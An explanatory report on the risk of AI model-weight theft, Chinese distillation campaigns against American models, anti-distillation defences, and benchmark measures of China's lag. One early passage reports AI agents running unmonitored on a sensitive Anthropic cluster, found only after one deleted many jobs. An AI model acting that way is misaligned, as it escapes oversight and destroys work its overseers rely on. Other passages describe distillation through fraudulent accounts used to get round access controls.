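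Security has probably improved during 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, partly because Mythos had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Such delays are the main drawback of better security, and a company in a close race with rivals will be reluctant to accept many of them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

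### Does no public case mean no theft?

Ynet pointed out that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. This lack of evidence is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public.

Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone thought it equally likely that a state had or had not stolen a leading model, and that one such theft in ten ever becomes public. Finding no public case then barely changes the estimate:

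(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47 per cent

If nine in ten thefts became public, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate from 50 to 9 per cent. The starting figure of 50 per cent is arbitrary, but the comparison holds for any other.

The true rate is probably closer to one in ten. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also reports that most intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them. Companies also have reasons not to disclose breaches. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 breach that April, and the public learned of it 15 months later from a newspaper.

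A company may also fail to notice a theft. The August report describes AI agents that ran unmonitored at Anthropic on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. The agents were the company's own, but the case shows that a leading developer could not see everything that happened on some of its most important machines.

There is better evidence against one kind of theft, in which a state steals an American model and gives it to its own companies. Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to copy American models by querying them, which would make little sense if they had the weights. Mahmood cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A company with a stolen frontier model could have closed that gap immediately. This evidence doesn't count against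 theft by an intelligence service that kept the weights for its own use, as it would have good reason to do.

### What would a stolen model be worth?

The seven-month gap is also the best argument that theft is no longer worth the trouble. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, including Kimi K3, so a state can legally download something close to what it could have stolen half a year earlier. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July 2026, and its benchmarks put the model second only to Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Chinese model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, according to the rud.is post.

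The argument works for models that are already on sale, but a thief could also take an unreleased one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it calls Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes the company describing a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad".

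Stealing a model before its release lengthens the thief's lead. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the public could not buy a model of that class until Fable 5 came out about four months later. If open-weight models took another seven months to catch up, a thief who stole Mythos Preview in February would be ahead of them for about eleven months.

Stealing a model also saves the cost of training one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the saving shrinks over time, as shown below for a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, using the same 20,000 chips and rental prices as the earlier worked case.

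| Time since the theft | FLOP needed to train an equal model | Days on 20,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 145 | $104–208 million |
| 8 months | 5 × 10^25 | 72 | $52–104 million |
| 16 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 36 | $26–52 million |
| 24 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 18 | $13–26 million |

After two years the thief has saved an eighth of the original sum. The table leaves out failed experiments, so the real saving is larger at every date. It also assumes the state knows the improved methods. A stolen model would stay useful for longer to a country with few experts and few chips than to China, provided the country had enough chips to run it.

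A stolen model can be useful even if better ones are available. Anthropic sells versions of Claude with extra post-training to the American government for use on secret and top-secret networks. A rival with the underlying weights could study the model in private to learn where it makes mistakes, and that knowledge would stay useful for as long as American officials used the model.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. An intelligence service that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat the discovery and then read messages it had intercepted years before. But the discovery may have depended as much on the researchers as on the model, which would make the weights alone less useful.

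A thief would also see the model's full reasoning, which is valuable for training another model and which Anthropic shows to customers only in summary. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow because tighter checks on customers and stronger defences against copying make it harder to reproduce a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

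## How much can be copied through a model's public interface?

A developer can copy much of a model's skill at particular tasks by querying it through its API and training another model on the answers. The developer doesn't get the weights this way, and gets only a small part of the model's knowledge, so it still has to pretrain a model or download one. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that a company can come close to a leading model's abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

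American companies and agencies have accused at least eight Chinese companies of doing this. In the largest campaign on record, Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models, by Anthropic's count. (An exchange is one request and its reply.)

### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The usual procedure has four steps:

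1. Collect questions or tasks of the kind the student should get better at.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining text, token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning.

In a small example published in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The case comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and government documents.

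The teacher can also score the student's many attempts at a task against written criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. This is useful for tasks that ordinary software can't check, such as writing a briefing.

Training on a teacher's answers takes little computing power. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, at about 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion weights, the rule of six operations per weight per token gives

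6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

or about three weeks on one H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Pretraining the same student on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss team did with Apertus, would take 3,750 times as much.

The examples can also save computing power in reinforcement learning, where the student learns only from tasks that it sometimes gets right. Suppose it solves a hard task once in 1,000 tries and the developer runs 64 attempts. The chance of at least one success is only 6 per cent (1 − 0.999^64), so the student usually learns nothing from them. If the teacher's worked examples raise the success rate to one in 20, the chance rises to 96 per cent (1 − 0.95^64).

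After that start, the student has to improve mostly from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text can't replace them. A developer copying a model therefore still needs many chips for post-training.

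Distillation also doesn't replace pretraining, because the student has to know a great deal before the examples help. DeepSeek's own experiment shows this. It distilled R1 into models that Alibaba had already pretrained, and Epoch AI lists the results (the weights are those active for each token):

| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
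| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Even the smallest student does well on MATH, but it scores 33.8 per cent on GPQA, not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing among the four options. A small model can probably learn from examples how to work through a maths problem, but science questions also require facts, which take weights to store.

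### What American companies and agencies have reported

According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026), OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about distillation on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' outputs automatically and of using third-party services to get round its access restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

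Anthropic gave figures on 23 February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three companies wanted different things:

- DeepSeek, with over 150,000 exchanges, asked Claude to write out reasoning and to grade answers. It also asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.
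- Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, concentrated on coding, data analysis, operating a computer and other tasks that require tools.
- MiniMax, with over 13 million, concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution. Other American companies have reported the same kind of activity, which makes the attribution more believable.

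The numbers had grown a lot by the time of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

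At its July rate, DeepSeek sent Claude as many requests in about four hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in all of the February disclosure. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock.

These totals may overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

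The forwarding also exposed government users of Chinese models by sending their files to an American company. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, asked what looked like Kimi to analyse surveillance-camera data about one person. A DeepSeek customer working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry exposed live passwords for a government database.

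#### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI called distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they also judged that the Chinese government likely knew about it.

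The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much their models gained from it.

Some of the details also can't be right as printed. The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions.

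They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure covers only the rental of chips for V3's final run, 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. It also leaves out experiments and salaries, and DeepSeek never presented it as the model's full cost.

The claim is only that the Chinese government knows about the practice, which is different from ordering it. The Reuters review found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but found no instruction to distil American models. Chinese regulators have known about the complaints since at least July 2026, when American officials raised them at meetings in Chengdu.

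#### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Most of the reply defends distillation as a technique, but the strongest American complaint is about the fake accounts.

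Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the advisory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

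#### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

In the most prominent allegation, the White House accused Moonshot in July of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, as Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported. The September advisory repeated the claim.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale only briefly before the shutdown in June, and it returned less than four weeks before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

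Anthropic's September report doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable. It mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which failed. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older Claude model. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges with Moonshot in the three months to July, when Moonshot was presumably finishing Kimi K3. Kimi K3 therefore quite likely learned something from Claude, but the public evidence that it learned from Fable is weak.

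### How much capability does distillation add?

Controlled experiments show large gains on easy material for small models trained on other models' output. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on reasoning written by three commercial models, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
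|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions with final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teacher model's reasoning accounted for nearly all of the student's gain on GSM8K. On MATH, it added one to five points beyond what the student learned from final answers alone. Much of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning to write out the steps, which almost any competent teacher could have taught it.

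Distillation is also less effective than reinforcement learning at teaching reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 base models. Reinforcement learning gave better results for models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and the best 32-billion-weight model trained this way also beat its distilled counterpart. Distillation is still attractive because it needs less computing power and engineering.

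Experiments on small models are weak evidence of how much distillation would help a company that already has a strong model, so Epoch AI relies on indirect evidence for that case. On GPQA, the R1 students matched models pretrained with several times more computing power, and the saving on MATH was far larger. But a student can match another model on one benchmark and still be worse in general. Olmo 3, whose developers used some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch treats that as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because other improvements contributed too. It estimates a several-fold saving but considers this a weak guess.

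Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates from the February disclosure that Moonshot and MiniMax, mostly MiniMax, collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples had 20 billion, so this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. At the same length they come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which is close to what Epoch says is enough to distil R1, so "negligible" may be too strong.

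Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of the amount of text used to train Apertus. No public source gives the actual length of the exchanges, and many may have been tests or duplicates.

#### The sceptics

A researcher at Zyphra, an American developer that also trains on other models' outputs, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that cutting off Chinese companies' access would not greatly hamper them. Distilled examples mostly help a model to get started, and DeepSeek has shown that a model can start without them. The R1 paper describes a version trained from a pretrained model using only reinforcement learning, which worked but was less efficient. China also has plenty of experts who could write examples by hand, as American companies pay people to do.

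Lambert reached a similar view in August, arguing that copied examples account for a shrinking share of a model's final performance because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of it. The best teacher model is also often smaller than the strongest one available, and may have open weights. He still expects distillation to be very useful when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

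A company that distils another company's model can overtake that model by adding good post-training of its own, though Lambert thinks this is unlikely. He recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. The fact that the Chinese distil American models therefore doesn't support Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's conclusion in September that they "can never get ahead".

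#### The other side

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors.

Anthropic reports that it found significant gains in its own experiments, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. But it published no numbers, and it has a commercial interest in the results.

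Better evidence comes from how the Chinese companies behaved and what happened once access became harder. They ran thousands of accounts for months and rebuilt their access after each ban, which suggests they could not easily do without it. In November Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One unnamed person blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

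A delay like this is about what moderate sceptics would expect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Z.ai and milder for large companies with their own data. On the present evidence, distillation saves a follower time and chips in each new area, and it probably explains a minority of China's progress. These conclusions are very uncertain because nobody outside the companies can compare a model with the one they would have built without copying.

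### Can developers stop it?

The most obvious defence is to keep distillers out. Anthropic uses software to look for suspicious patterns of requests, bans the accounts that send them, and can require users to prove their identity. This works only partly, because resellers can open accounts faster than a company can close them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

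Some access has also been legal. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

A developer can also show customers less, as Anthropic does by giving them only a summary of Claude's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries still helped student models noticeably, but less than full reasoning did, and final answers alone generally helped least. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of various defences, using one Qwen model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. Only withholding the reasoning clearly hurt the student, and only in mathematics, where it kept 46 per cent of the performance it reached with no defence in place. In the other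 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, it kept at least 93 per cent. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking it.

#### Altered answers

The American agencies recommend going further and subtly changing the replies to suspected distillers. Researchers have found ways to do this that keep the answers usable for people. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has the teacher reason normally and then rewrites the reasoning so that students learn less from it. Students with 4 and 8 billion weights did worse after training on the rewritten text. When the researchers instead told the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start, the students performed within 3 per cent of normal, so the separate rewriting step matters. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tries to avoid that step by having the teacher answer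 in an unusual style.

Altered answers have two weaknesses. The September report on defences and reinforcement learning found that the protection breaks down easily if the student model goes on to learn from its own attempts, which every serious developer now has its models do, though the defence may still raise the cost of copying. The software will also sometimes mistake an ordinary customer, such as a hospital or a bank, for a distiller, and that customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies note that real distillers already check the quality of the answers they receive.

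### Is copying answers different from copying books?

American developers trained their models on vast amounts of text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. Just Security, which favours sanctions, calls this an obvious counterargument that any serious treatment has to address. The Zyphra post adds that American companies in effect distil people by paying experts to write down how they solve problems.

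The comparison with paid experts is weak because the experts agree to the work. The comparison with scraped text is much stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, and it is hard to see why that restriction should count for more than the wishes of an author whose work they used. The Chinese companies are also accused of fraud, including the use of fake identities and stolen credit cards, and of passing their own customers' private data to another company.

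Beijing is right that American developers learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts. The models that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling also include one with published weights, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b.

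### Has Washington punished anyone?

Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft in July 2026, after the speculation about Kimi K3. On 23 July he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. By early December there was no public sign of an outcome or of any sanctions for distillation. When Reuters asked about the subject on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred to earlier statements by officials, including Bessent's from July. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but for helping to modernise the Chinese military, not for distillation.

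The US government could act without a new law. Just Security proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. Listing them requires only reasonable cause to believe that they threaten American security interests. The President could then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and cut them off from the dollar system if they continued.

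Criminal charges look harder to bring. Distillation itself is not illegal, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. Charges for using false credentials to get access fit the facts better, but American courts can't easily reach defendants in China.

Sanctions would probably have a limited effect, because Chinese technology companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. They would also risk retaliation. Beijing has restricted exports of critical minerals in earlier disputes, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. The administration spent the autumn preparing for meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping, which may partly explain why it has not yet acted.

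## How far have the controls slowed China's best models?

In most tests from 2026, the best Chinese models did about as well as American models that had come out four to eight months earlier. The chip controls probably account for a few months of delay, but nobody has measured their effect directly. Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals, and they have partly offset the controls by copying American models and renting or smuggling chips.

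### How test scores become months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the American government. It borrows a method from the study of school examinations, called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an unknown ability θ, every task has an unknown difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

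p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving any task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, V4 Pro would succeed about 39 per cent of the time.

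CAISI converts this to months by drawing a line through the best American models' scores by release date. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, released in August 2025, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months. American models gained roughly 460 points in that time, or nearly 60 a month, so the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public.

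| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
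| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics, where every model scores close to full marks, but did far worse on the two private tests. One likely reason is that companies prepare for the public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many developers, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Benchmarks also become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge models from different years on one fixed set, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

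Even with good benchmarks, a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the next better American model, the next worse one, or a smooth line through all the American models' scores. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 that July. A Chinese model that scored 147 in December 2025 would be five months behind Grok 4 but seven and a half months behind o3. The smooth line, which scaling01 prefers and CAISI uses, gives an answer in between.

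### What the testers found

CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it helps that other testers have reached similar figures. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking skills with 70 short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model has to break into. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

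CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking. The table's gaps for GLM-5.2 are the times between its release and the releases of those two models. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | Gap in months |
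|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Five areas | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Four areas | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Leading Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

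*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, finds a gap of six to seven months in hacking for August's GLM-5.3. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, which was only two months old at the time.

Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch compared open and closed models rather than countries, but the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. The average gap is eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A four-month lag behind the whole American industry is therefore about eight months of progress at OpenAI alone.

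All these comparisons use released models. American developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is longer.

#### Kimi K3's hacking tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap with U.S. models. When it came out in July 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

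A week after the release, the British and American institutes jointly published much less favorable results. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most serious attacks run the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

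The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

The institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only some of their usual tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results show what those models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The simulated network had no defenders. But the differences are too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in general ability, but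 Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, below the 38 and 41 per cent that CAISI had measured for those two earlier in the month.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. American companies try hard to block hacking requests, so answers copied from their models would presumably contain few good examples of hacking. But Anthropic claims that distillation can pass on hacking skills even through exchanges about other subjects, and the test results don't settle the question.

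#### The autumn

By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place on Artificial Analysis' ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, while Kimi K3's abilities had not changed. The gap will therefore look smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one.

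In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* adds that the gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a 3 per cent gap in score doesn't show that the gap in time is small, because score gaps vary by benchmark. V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but 34 points behind on PortBench.

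In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' index, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that put the Chinese models somewhat further behind. Tom's Hardware also warned that the gap could grow to nine months, but it named no source for that number, and the Epoch AI result it mentioned covers only hacking.

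### Signs that the controls hold developers back

The most direct evidence comes from people inside the Chinese companies. In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that if the company lost all its computing power abroad, it expected a year or more between major releases instead of six months. One person said the November rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. These are forecasts from unnamed people, and companies hoping for looser rules have a reason to stress the harm.

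Statements from founders are rarer. In 2026 someone leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang, about the company's computing power and Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks them against technical papers and supply-chain data, and leaves open how close China is to training leading models entirely on its own hardware.

Prices are stronger evidence that China is short of chips, since Chinese buyers pay several times what an Nvidia server costs elsewhere. But some of that premium reflects Chinese policy, because Beijing held back H200s for most of 2026.

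#### Money

Chinese developers would be short of computing power even without controls, because they have less to spend. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's index, puts private American AI investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's. That comparison leaves out Chinese government funds, which Stanford estimates at $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

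A shortage of money is less likely to be what holds back the largest Chinese companies. In 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered weaker, uncontrolled graphics cards worth over $35 billion at list prices. With that much to spend, they would very likely have bought better chips if they had been allowed to. The controls therefore probably constrain these companies most, while a start-up such as Moonshot would run out of money sooner.

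#### Talent, power and data

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, tests several other explanations. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at American developers.

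Qian also writes that researchers in China are less free to try new ideas because computing power is scarce, which makes the jobs less attractive. If so, the controls reduce China's access to researchers as well as chips, and talent is not a fully separate explanation.

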